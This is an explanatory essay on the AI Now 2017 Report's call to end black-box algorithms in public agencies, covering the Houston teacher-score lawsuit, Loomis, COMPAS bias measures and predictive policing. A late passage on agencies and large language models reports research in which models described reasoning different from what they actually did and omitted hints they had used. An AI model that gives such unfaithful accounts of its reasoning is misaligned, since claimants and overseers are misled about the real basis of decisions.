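# The AI Now 2017 Report and its call to end black-box AI in core public agencies

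## Where the report came from and what it recommended

The *AI Now 2017 Report*, by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), is a 36-page review of research on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University (NYU), published it on October 18, 2017, with ten recommendations for governments, companies and researchers. The first is that "core public agencies", meaning those responsible for high-stakes public functions such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, should stop using "black box" AI and algorithmic systems. An algorithmic system is any computer procedure that scores, ranks or decides. It is a black box when outsiders cannot examine how it works or how well it performs, because its owner keeps it secret, nobody has tested it, or it is too complex to follow.

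### From a White House symposium to an institute

AI Now began as a symposium that NYU's Information Law Institute and the Obama White House held in New York on July 7, 2016. It addressed what AI would do to society and the economy over the next five to ten years. Its co-chairs were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* reports that research groups at both companies supported the event. The symposium was the last of four workshops in a White House initiative on the future of AI. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts met behind closed doors, and an evening program was open to the public. The themes were inequality, labor, ethics and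 healthcare.

A first report had come out by that September. Boing Boing's *The AI Now Report* (2016) highlighted three of its proposals: to involve marginalized people in the oversight of AI, to make AI researchers a more diverse group, and to amend two US statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so that neither would hinder independent audits. An audit is an examination of a system's design, data or results by someone who neither built nor runs it. The 2017 list again includes auditing and the make-up of the field, but not the statutory amendments.

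At the second symposium, held at the MIT Media Lab in the summer of 2017, Crawford and Whittaker (2017), in *AI Now 2017 Symposium*, said that their earlier partner, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, was no longer active on AI. They also announced a research institute in New York, with the American Civil Liberties Union as its first partner. Foundations provided funding. In July, Data & Society (2017), a research organization, listed itself and AI Now among nine recipients of support from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. In October, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a post to guide research on AI and civil rights. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation supported the report itself, according to the AI Now Institute's (2017) press release.

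The report came out four weeks before NYU formally launched the institute on November 15, 2017, with six of its schools as partners. The founders, Crawford and Whittaker, had joined the engineering faculty, and NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* also lists their continuing roles at Microsoft and Google. The report's title page names these employers too. The advisory board drew mainly on law, government and academia, but it also included Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, according to text from a Quartz story on Downes.ca. In the report a month earlier, Campolo and colleagues had cited DeepMind's acquisition of British patient data as an example of how poorly democratic processes oversee the industry.

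### A review with a wide definition of AI

Alex Campolo and Madelyn Sanfilippo, both of NYU, wrote the report with Whittaker and Crawford. Andrew Selbst, of Yale's Information Society Project and Data & Society, and Solon Barocas, of Cornell, edited it. They reviewed recent scholarship, focusing on the previous twelve months, and ran no experiments of their own. Their 191 footnotes cite journal articles, working papers, government documents and a good deal of journalism. Each finding is therefore as strong as the study or news story behind it, and the strength of these sources varies a lot. The footnotes also seem inconsistent with *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger* (Gershgorn, 2017), which claimed that there was almost no research on how AI affects society.

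The authors had help from a workshop of 100 invited researchers. The report reflects a range of views from that meeting, according to *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, the AI Now Institute's announcement published with the report. The recommendations, however, represent the institute's own position, and the authors thank the workshop's experts but do not present them as signatories.

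The text covers four areas:

- Labor and automation, which includes the use of software to manage workers as well as to replace them.
- Bias and inclusion, which takes in both skewed systems and the narrow range of people who build them.
- Rights and liberties, with material on policing, courts, immigration enforcement and privacy.
- Ethics and governance, mostly about codes of conduct for the field and the military origins of much AI research.

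The AI Now 2017 Report explains its use of the term "AI" in a footnote. It starts from a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who found no single definition in the field's history but four different goals: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Campolo and colleagues do not choose among these. They use "AI" for "a broad assemblage of technologies", from early rule-based systems to deep neural networks, all of which depend on data and computing infrastructure.

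In a rule-based system, a person writes each step. A welfare agency's program might, for instance, cut a payment by a fixed sum once household income passes a threshold. Nobody writes such steps for a deep neural network. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the examples it receives, and a person cannot read the finished weights as reasons. Only the neural network is inherently hard to understand, but a claimant who cannot see the welfare program's threshold is in much the same position as one whose payment depends on a neural network. A black box in the report's sense can therefore be old, simple software or even a short formula that its owner has not released.

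### What agencies and companies should do

Recommendation 1 is the only one addressed to agencies as users of AI. It covers pre-trained models (models an agency adopts after someone else has trained them), systems licensed from vendors, and procedures created by an agency's own staff. The AI Now 2017 Report bases the recommendation on due process. In US constitutional law, procedural due process is the right to notice and a fair chance to contest a government decision that takes away liberty or property. The report says that, at a minimum, such systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review, and subject to standards of accountability. The press release used blunter language, saying that agencies should "immediately cease" using black-box systems.

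The AI Now Institute argued that companies should take the same care with AI in high-stakes settings as is taken with new drugs, because many people suffer when things go wrong. A new drug must go through scientific trials before it reaches the market, and its medium- and long-term effects are monitored afterward.

Recommendation 2, which corresponds to the trials, says that before releasing a system, a company should test whether it will amplify biases and errors from the training data (the examples from which a system learns), the algorithm or some other design choice. The company should publish its methods and assumptions along with the results, and mark versions clearly so that outsiders can follow updates. The institute put this duty on those who develop and profit from the systems. It acknowledged that the field was a long way from standardized tests, so it wanted the methods published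 for others to criticize and improve.

Recommendation 3 says that companies should keep monitoring a system after release, across different contexts and communities, because laboratory testing will not catch every problem. The monitoring should be open, academically rigorous and accountable to the public, and where the stakes are high, it should prioritize the experiences of traditionally marginalized communities. The announcement raises a further difficulty with general-purpose products, to which customers can add ready-made components such as face recognition or emotion detection. The institute suggested that makers consider licensing such models only for approved uses.

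The comparison with drugs fits the order of testing and release better than it fits enforcement. A drug maker must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug. Under recommendations 2 and 3, a company tests its own product, publishes the results and releases it, and no outside body can stop it. In their symposium talk, the founders, Crawford and Whittaker, had cited computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal for a National Algorithm Safety Board to monitor algorithmic systems and judge whether they were safe. The ten recommendations do not include such a board.

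### Work for researchers, policymakers and standard-setters

Recommendations 4 to 7 concern knowledge and standards that, in the authors' view, did not yet exist.

In Recommendation 4, the AI Now 2017 Report calls for more research and policymaking on the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate or steer workers, now often called algorithmic management. This would add to the existing work on job losses, with particular attention to the manipulation of workers' behavior and to bias in hiring and promotion. The announcement gives the example of HireVue, a company whose video-interview software analyzed applicants' speech, body language and tone to see whether they matched an employer's "top performers".

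In recommendation 5, the report calls for standards for tracking where a training dataset came from, how its makers developed it and who has used it, throughout its life. It also recommends that social scientists examine the datasets already in use. The reasoning is that data records human history, including its prejudices, and that machine learning is very good at picking up statistical patterns but tends to drop unusual cases as it generalizes. Someone who takes over a dataset without its history has little chance of knowing what is missing from it.

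In Recommendation 6, Campolo and colleagues warned people who study bias that searching for a one-time technical "fix" for fairness risked oversimplifying how societies work, since education, healthcare and criminal justice each have their own history of discrimination and of efforts against it. They wanted computer scientists to work with people who know those histories, because engineers might otherwise optimize a system without knowing what to optimize for.

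Finally, recommendation 7 calls for strong standards for auditing AI systems in actual use, or "in the wild", and for a publicly accountable process for setting them that is open to periodic revision. According to the announcement, no established methods existed for measuring a system's effects in a particular social setting. An agency that followed recommendation 1 in 2017 and opened its software to public audit could therefore have found no agreed way to conduct one. Recommendation 7 does not specify who should write the standards or by when.

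### Who builds AI

Recommendation 8 is that companies, universities and conferences should publish data on how many women, minorities and members of other marginalized groups take part in AI research and development. The reasoning is that developers' interests, needs and life experiences shape what they make, so a field drawn from a narrow group will overlook things. The announcement gives the examples of voice recognition that fails to "hear" women and AI assistants that fail to give information on women's health.

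The report cites National Science Foundation figures on the field's lack of diversity. Women made up about 18 percent of computer science graduates in the United States and only 11 percent of computer engineers. African Americans and Hispanics together held 11 percent of technology jobs, though they made up 27 percent of the population. The report also uses history to show that this imbalance was not inevitable. Early programming was considered secretarial work, and women did most of it, often underpaid and rarely credited. Only men attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, where AI took shape as a field. Margaret Masterman, who founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit, did pioneering work on the computer processing of language, but male colleagues and students got the credit.

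These figures describe computing as a whole, not AI. The AI Now 2017 Report acknowledges this gap and asks for better data because of it. The 18 and 11 percent also come from different groups, graduates in one subject and workers in one occupation, so the difference between them does not measure how many women leave. It is plausible that a uniform workforce leads to biased products, and the report's examples fit that claim, but it cites no comparison of systems built by more and less diverse teams. The report does not treat recruitment as enough, and Recommendation 8 also includes a deeper assessment of workplace cultures to make workplaces "more genuinely inclusive".

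Recommendation 9 applies similar reasoning to expertise, calling on the AI industry to hire people from outside computer science and engineering, such as social scientists and legal scholars, and give them power over decisions. Campolo and colleagues trace the problem to the same Dartmouth meeting, after which a relatively closed community favored mathematics, computer science and engineering over disciplines that could have made the discussion of ethics more rigorous. Much of the research had since moved into companies, often without peer review or oversight. According to the announcement, engineers should not have to be experts in criminal justice, just as lawyers are not expected to optimize neural networks. Giving the outside experts power is the more demanding part of the recommendation, because a company can easily hire a sociologist and then ignore their advice.

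### Ethical codes

By 2017 several organizations had written principles for AI, including the engineering association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute and the Association for Computing Machinery. The report classes these as "soft governance", meaning industry standards and technical practices used in place of law. Recommendation 10 calls for strong oversight and accountability to accompany such codes, and for more work to connect their general principles to the everyday work of developing, promoting and releasing products.

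Campolo and colleagues argued for this because nobody was tracking whether the AI industry followed its ethical guidelines, and nobody could tell whether following them changed a system's effects. The codes relied on companies to adopt them voluntarily, and the means of monitoring and enforcing them were limited. They rarely addressed the unequal power between those who build AI and those who live with it, or the question of who would define a phrase like "social good". Campolo and colleagues contrasted this with bioethics, which has enforcement mechanisms as well as values, although how these applied to medical AI was often unclear. They also worried that companies would use ethics as marketing.

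Recommendation 10 does not specify who should do the overseeing. The AI Now 2017 Report states that the responsibility fell on "creators and regulators", who had few incentives to change, and that the Trump administration was unlikely to support ethical frameworks for AI.

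## What ending black-box systems would require, and the case for and against

The four fields in recommendation 1 are only examples of high-stakes areas, and the AI Now 2017 Report gives no test for which other agencies count as "core". A police department, a public hospital, a benefits office and a school district plainly do. An immigration agency probably does too, since Campolo and colleagues include deportation software among their concerns about rights.

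The recommendation is less clear about which systems it covers. It lists "the unreviewed or unvalidated use of pre-trained models", then vendors' AI systems and in-house processes. If "unreviewed or unvalidated" applies to the whole list, an agency may keep a vendor's product that somebody has properly reviewed. If it applies only to pre-trained models, every vendor's product counts as a black box, however well tested. The first reading is more likely, because under the second an agency would have to give up even a simple, published formula that its own staff had written.

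### A ban or a condition of use

The AI Now 2017 Report says core public agencies "should no longer use" black-box systems, but it also states a minimum of public auditing and accountability standards. These demands do not fit together easily, because an agency that has stopped using a system has nothing left to audit.

The recommendation can be read as a ban, with auditing as a fallback until the systems are gone. The press release's call to cease immediately supports this reading, as does the AI Now Institute's comment that the recommendation would be "a significant shift". It can also be read as a condition of use, under which an agency may run a system once outsiders can examine it, because the system is then no longer a black box. The phrase "unreviewed or unvalidated" supports this second reading.

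In press coverage that the AI Now Institute posted on its site, Crawford wanted people to know how the systems that make decisions about them work and how those systems have been tested, and to have due process protections equivalent to those for human decisions. Crawford added that an agency can sometimes share information about a system and its performance without disclosing the code, which may be a company's intellectual property. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* interpreted the recommendation as a call to phase out the systems until people understood them better, and assumed that it was mostly about deep learning.

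Under either reading, the immediate result is that an agency must stop using a secret, untested system. A ban on all opaque systems would also remove one that outsiders can test thoroughly but nobody can explain, while a condition of use could let it stay.

### Secrecy, lack of testing and complexity

The remedy depends on why a system is opaque. If the cause is secrecy, which is a matter of law and contracts, an agency can end it by refusing to buy software whose maker will not disclose enough. An untested system needs a study of its results on the people the agency actually serves. Neither remedy makes a complex model understandable. People still cannot interpret a neural network's weights after its owner publishes them, so an agency that needs reasons for a model's decisions must choose a simpler model or find a reliable way to explain the complex one.

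Campolo and colleagues touch on all these problems without separating them. They cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who found that it is difficult, and sometimes technically impossible, to understand how a system reached a decision. For this reason, they write, bias often comes to light only when someone finds unequal outcomes afterward. They also cite legal scholars, including Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wanted safeguards at every stage, from data collection to public audits of scoring systems. The report does not work through a due process case. The best example from 2017, a dispute between teachers and a school district in Houston, appears only in the announcement.

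### The Houston teachers' case

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by "value added", a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributes to students' progress on standardized tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with its own software, EVAAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the method in outline. The software compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

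teacher's index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher at −2.01 was therefore rated differently from one at −1.99, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two.

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and individual teachers sued in 2014.

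The due process argument depends on the teachers' property interest in their jobs. Most had this interest under their contracts, and Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge, found that the district's policy realistically threatened it. The district therefore owed them a fair procedure. Under the precedents Smith applied, the district had to tell a teacher facing dismissal the cause in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it.

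Houston's teachers could not do this. SAS kept its algorithms and software secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the computer code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone else's results. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

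Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over positive drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had learned about the laboratory's general methods and had a chance to question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' position was stronger in one respect, because a drug test is a routine way of detecting a substance, while experts still disputed whether value-added scores measured effectiveness.

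The district objected that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed but said that protecting those secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. He concluded that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets protected.

### What the Houston ruling decided

The ruling of May 4, 2017 was narrower than later accounts suggested. The district had asked for summary judgment, meaning a victory without a trial. Smith granted it on every claim except procedural due process, which could go forward. The claims he rejected included the argument that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers. Smith wrote that even if all the teachers' criticisms of the method were right, the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The successful argument concerned whether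 anyone could check that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method, not whether the method measured good teaching.

Courthouse News accurately reported that the court had refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claims. But the AI Now Institute wrote that the teachers had "successfully sued" over an algorithm that was "exposed to be deeply flawed", and Nextgov reported that a "circuit court" had found a violation of their rights. Judge Smith sat in a district court, and although the opinion strongly favors the teachers on procedure, the court never issued a final judgment.

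The parties settled in October 2017. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the union's *Federal Suit Settlement* (AFT), the restriction applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The settlement therefore doesn't ban the scores outright, but the local union's president, Zeph Capo, expected it to work as a ban because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standard.

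The case supports recommendation 1 where a secret score threatens someone's job, benefits or freedom. It also suggests that the stated minimum may be too low. A public audit could find EVAAS sound on average and still miss a data-entry mistake in one teacher's score. Crawford's suggestion of disclosure without code might not have helped either, since the teachers' expert testified that checking a score required the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. But due process does not cover everything a core public agency does. A health department that uses software to decide which restaurants to inspect first takes nothing from anyone, so the argument for opening that system has to rest on good administration.

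### *Loomis* and trade secrets in criminal trials

A year before the Houston ruling, a similar argument failed in a criminal case. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, to six years in prison. The judge cited a high-risk score from COMPAS, risk assessment software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that Loomis argued the tool violated due process, either because its secrecy kept him from challenging its validity or because it considered gender.

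The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in July 2016. It held that a sentencing judge could consider a COMPAS score "if used properly", a phrase that equivant, the tool's maker, quotes in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*. The justices reasoned that the score had not determined the sentence because the judge had also relied on independent factors.

The decision was only a partial endorsement. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices limited how judges could use the scores. They also noted that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population and acknowledged concerns about race (discussed in the next section). The opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* calls for the justice system to keep up with research and continuously assess such tools. According to Written Description (2017), a law blog, the US Supreme Court asked for the federal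 government's views on the case, then declined to hear it.

Smith cited *Loomis* in a footnote as a case about a "non-determinative factor". The Houston district had tried the same defense, calling the value-added score only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe that an officer could freely disregard the score the district used to define ineffective teachers. The weight of the score therefore mattered in both cases. The problem with the *Loomis* approach is that a judge can nearly always name other reasons for a sentence, and nobody can tell how much the score influenced the judge's view of those reasons.

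Secrecy also affects evidence at trial. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, describes developers who refuse to tell defendants or their lawyers how forensic and other tools work. One defendant, Billy Ray Johnson, was convicted largely on a DNA analysis by TrueAllele, a program whose maker had let no outsider examine its source code. In the abstract that Data & Society published, Wexler calls a trade secret privilege in criminal cases "harmful, ahistorical, and unnecessary". The legal scholar Natalie Ram adds, in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, that developers do not need such secrecy to produce well-designed tools. Campolo and colleagues cite Wexler's work but mention neither *Loomis* nor the Houston case.

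### The pneumonia model

Disclosure would have solved much of the problem in these cases, but it would have helped little in the medical example from the AI Now Institute's announcement, an AI system that missed a major risk factor in pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes that case.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as higher risk about 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another model learned readable rules from the same data, and one of the rules was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

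The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they got such good treatment that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the treatment that made them appear safe. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers could not tell what else it had learned, so they decided against using it on patients. The announcement overstates the system's use by describing it as one "used to triage" patients.

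Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both accurate and readable. It calculates risk as a sum:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of factors

Doctors can plot each term as a graph. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but doctors could now see and correct it. On the pneumonia data, the model performed slightly better than random forests, a more complex method.

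Ordinary testing would not have caught the error, because patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. The example is a good argument against relying on accuracy tests alone. It also shows that a readable model must be read by someone with the right knowledge, since a programmer with no hospital experience might have mistaken the asthma effect for a real discovery.

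### Human judgment, accuracy and explanation

One objection is that people are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics often hold software to a higher standard than human officials. We ask judges to give reasons for a sentence, not to explain the neural activity behind it, and those reasons may leave out biases the judges are unaware of.

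This is a fair objection to demanding a full explanation of a model's inner workings. It is weaker against the Houston ruling, which gave teachers a chance to check their scores, just as the air traffic controllers should have been able to check their drug tests. Crawford also asked only for equivalent protection. One reason to be stricter with software is that an error in a shared formula can affect every case in a district, while an official's mistake usually affects only the cases that official handles.

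A stronger objection is that giving up opaque models could make decisions worse. The AI Now 2017 Report acknowledges, in one sentence, a bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Kleinberg and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train a model, made up of many small decision trees, to predict who would miss court if released. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk.

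This comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers therefore relied on the fact that some judges were more lenient than others with similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to select some of them for jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. In the full simulation, using the model could reduce failures by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 42 percent without increasing failures.

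These are large gains, and an agency that rejected every complex model would risk losing them. But they come from a simulation, and real judges might ignore the predictions or follow them selectively. Campolo and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who asks what kinds of risk can justify jailing people who have not been convicted, a question that better prediction does not answer. The study is also a poor argument for secrecy, because it describes its data and methods and tests its results at length, which is close to what recommendation 1 would require of an agency under the condition-of-use reading.

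Simple models can sometimes match the accuracy of complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) describes a short list of rules that used only age, sex and number of prior offenses and predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin also distrusts the common practice of explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one, because the explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the original does. The argument for simple models is strongest for records with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. An agency has good reason to try a simple model first, but one may not work well enough for images or free text.

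New and Castro (2018), of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, object to general transparency and explanation requirements in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*. They would instead require a system's operator to be able to verify that it works as intended, and to identify and correct harmful results. Houston's school district would not have met this requirement, since it never checked its scores. But if only the operator verifies the system, a teacher with a wrong score still has to trust the district's checks.

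Crawford had also written about the limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford 2018), which argues that disclosure achieves little when recipients cannot understand the information or have no power to act on it. An agency can even hide a problem by releasing too much material. This may be why recommendation 1 calls for accountability standards as well as audits, but the recommendation does not specify who would enforce them or what would happen to an agency that failed.

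### Agencies and large language models

The two readings differ most over large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which an agency might use to summarize benefit claims or draft decisions. Publishing such a model's weights ends the secrecy but hardly reduces the complexity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the carry-the-one method taught in school, but the tracing had shown a different procedure.

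A model's stated reasons are therefore unreliable evidence of how it reached an answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. An agency that attached such reasoning to a refusal of benefits could be giving the claimant a plausible explanation that was not the real one.

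If a ban covered systems that are opaque because they are complex, an agency could not use a language model for high-stakes decisions, however well it performed. A rule that set conditions for use would allow this after outsiders had tested the model on cases like the agency's own. The agency would also need to keep records of its prompts and outputs, and to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model, since results for one version may not hold for the next.

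Testing would still not give an individual claimant a fair hearing. A fair hearing would require an official to decide from the file and state the facts and the rule behind the decision, so that the claimant could dispute them without knowing anything about the model. If officials merely signed what the model drafted, the claimant would be in much the same position as Houston's teachers.

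## The report's evidence on bias and on work

A hearing lets a person dispute a single decision, but it helps less against a bias that affects thousands of decisions. The AI Now Institute gave this as another reason for recommendation 1, citing the previous year's studies of bias.

### Two meanings of bias

Campolo and colleagues distinguish two senses of "bias." In statistics, it means systematic error. Selection bias, for instance, arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to be sampled, and face recognition software trained on one racial group may be less accurate on others as a result. In law and everyday speech, bias means prejudgment or unequal treatment. The report uses the second, normative sense and warns that some people have an interest in discussing only the first because it sounds neutral.

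The two senses of bias often overlap, but a system can be accurate and still unfair. A lender's model may predict defaults well but deny loans to people who are poor because of past discrimination. Campolo and colleagues note that this kind of bias can be profitable, so a company may have little reason to remove it.

Bias can enter a system in several ways. The training data may come from an unrepresentative group, as when OpenAI used a year of messages from the forum Reddit to teach a model to "speak". People label much of the data by hand, and their assumptions go into the labels. A system may also face situations its designers did not plan for. For example, a mapping app that sends some drivers on indirect routes to spread traffic cannot detect that one of them is rushing to a hospital. Finally, bias can enter because developers come from a narrow group, a problem that recommendation 8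 addresses.

One medical example in the report is backward. Campolo and colleagues write that doctors overdiagnose diabetes in African Americans with sickle cell anemia because earlier studies excluded them. The article they cite, by Mary Lacy and colleagues in *JAMA* (2017), is about sickle cell trait, the usually harmless condition of carrying one copy of the gene. Carriers scored lower on a standard diabetes test than their blood sugar warranted, so the test was more likely to miss the disease than to overdiagnose it.

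### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The report's best-known example of bias is COMPAS, the risk assessment tool in the *Loomis* case. ProPublica describes its test of the tool in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

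COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The journalists treated scores of 5 and above, which the company labels medium or high, as "higher risk". They compared errors for 7,214 defendants. The first row below is calculated from their counts. The second is the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but were marked as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
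| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk and did reoffend, as a share of all rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The company that made COMPAS, then called Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. Using the kind of figure in the last row, it argued that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one, a property known as predictive parity.

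Northpointe also found mistakes in the analysis. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica admitted that time intervals overlapped for four of 10,985 defendants, an error that did not change the outcome. A later paper, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), identified a larger error. The journalists had kept too many reoffenders in their data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. This changed the figures in the first and last rows but had little effect on the false positive rates, so the gap that made the study famous remains.

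Campolo and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports. They call COMPAS "racially-biased" and describe it as a sentencing tool, but the scores came from pretrial decisions in one county. Their passage on the study also omits the company's reply. Elsewhere they are more careful, noting that jailing defendants makes such scores hard to check, a difficulty that also arises in the New York bail study.

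The study also helps show what outsiders can learn about a secret system. The journalists needed only scores, court records and a strong open-records law, not the source code. But they could not explain why the errors differed by race. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment, but did not disclose the calculations.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe were each using a reasonable measure of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a tool can almost never satisfy both kinds at once. (The first two also worked on the bail study.) They set three conditions:

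- Calibration: of the people to whom the tool gives a 60 percent risk, about 60 percent reoffend, in each group.
- Balance for people who do not reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for people who do reoffend: their average score is also the same in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. They can nearly hold only if one of those conditions is nearly met. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as to software.

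A simplified example with yes-or-no predictions shows the problem. Groups A and B each have 100 people, including 60 reoffenders in A and 30 in B. In each group, a tool flags 80 percent of the reoffenders, and 75 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 60 | 30 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 48 | 24 |
| All people flagged | 64 | 32 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 16 | 8 |
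| People who did not reoffend | 40 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 16/40 = 40% | 8/70 = 11% |

The tool treats both groups alike by two measures, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to be flagged. The general relation is:

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − p)/p × c

Here r is the share of the group that reoffends, p is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. If p and c are the same for both groups but r differs, false positives must differ too.

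Any repair would make the tool worse in another way. To bring group A's rate down to 11 percent while keeping p at 75 percent, the tool could flag only about 14 of the group's 60 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 40 percent would mean flagging 28 people who will not reoffend instead of 8, and most flags in that group would then be wrong.

This is the best argument for recommendation 6, which warns against one-time technical fixes. A programmer can equalize any one of these measures, but choosing among them means deciding how bad it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended, compared with releasing someone who will. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately left that choice open. Technical work still matters, because a more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes about everyone, and COMPAS had plenty of room to improve. When one of two defendants reoffended, it ranked that person as the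 higher risk only about 64 percent of the time.

The theorem also takes each group's reoffending rate as given. ProPublica measured that rate by new arrests rather than new crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police look for crime.

### The PredPol simulation in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) studied this problem using PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, PredPol learns from the type, place and time of past crimes, using an algorithm that originally predicted seismic activity after an earthquake.

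Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of the algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug crime records to predict where drug crimes would occur in 2011. They compared the predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on census data and a national survey of drug use. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere. Estimated drug use was much more evenly spread. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the places they already patrolled and subjected black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar estimated drug use.

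The researchers then assumed that officers would find additional crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then recommended the same places even more strongly. Critics questioned whether users' homes were a good guide to where drug crimes happen. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession, not selling. It adds that the feedback effect does not depend on the estimate, since extra patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative.

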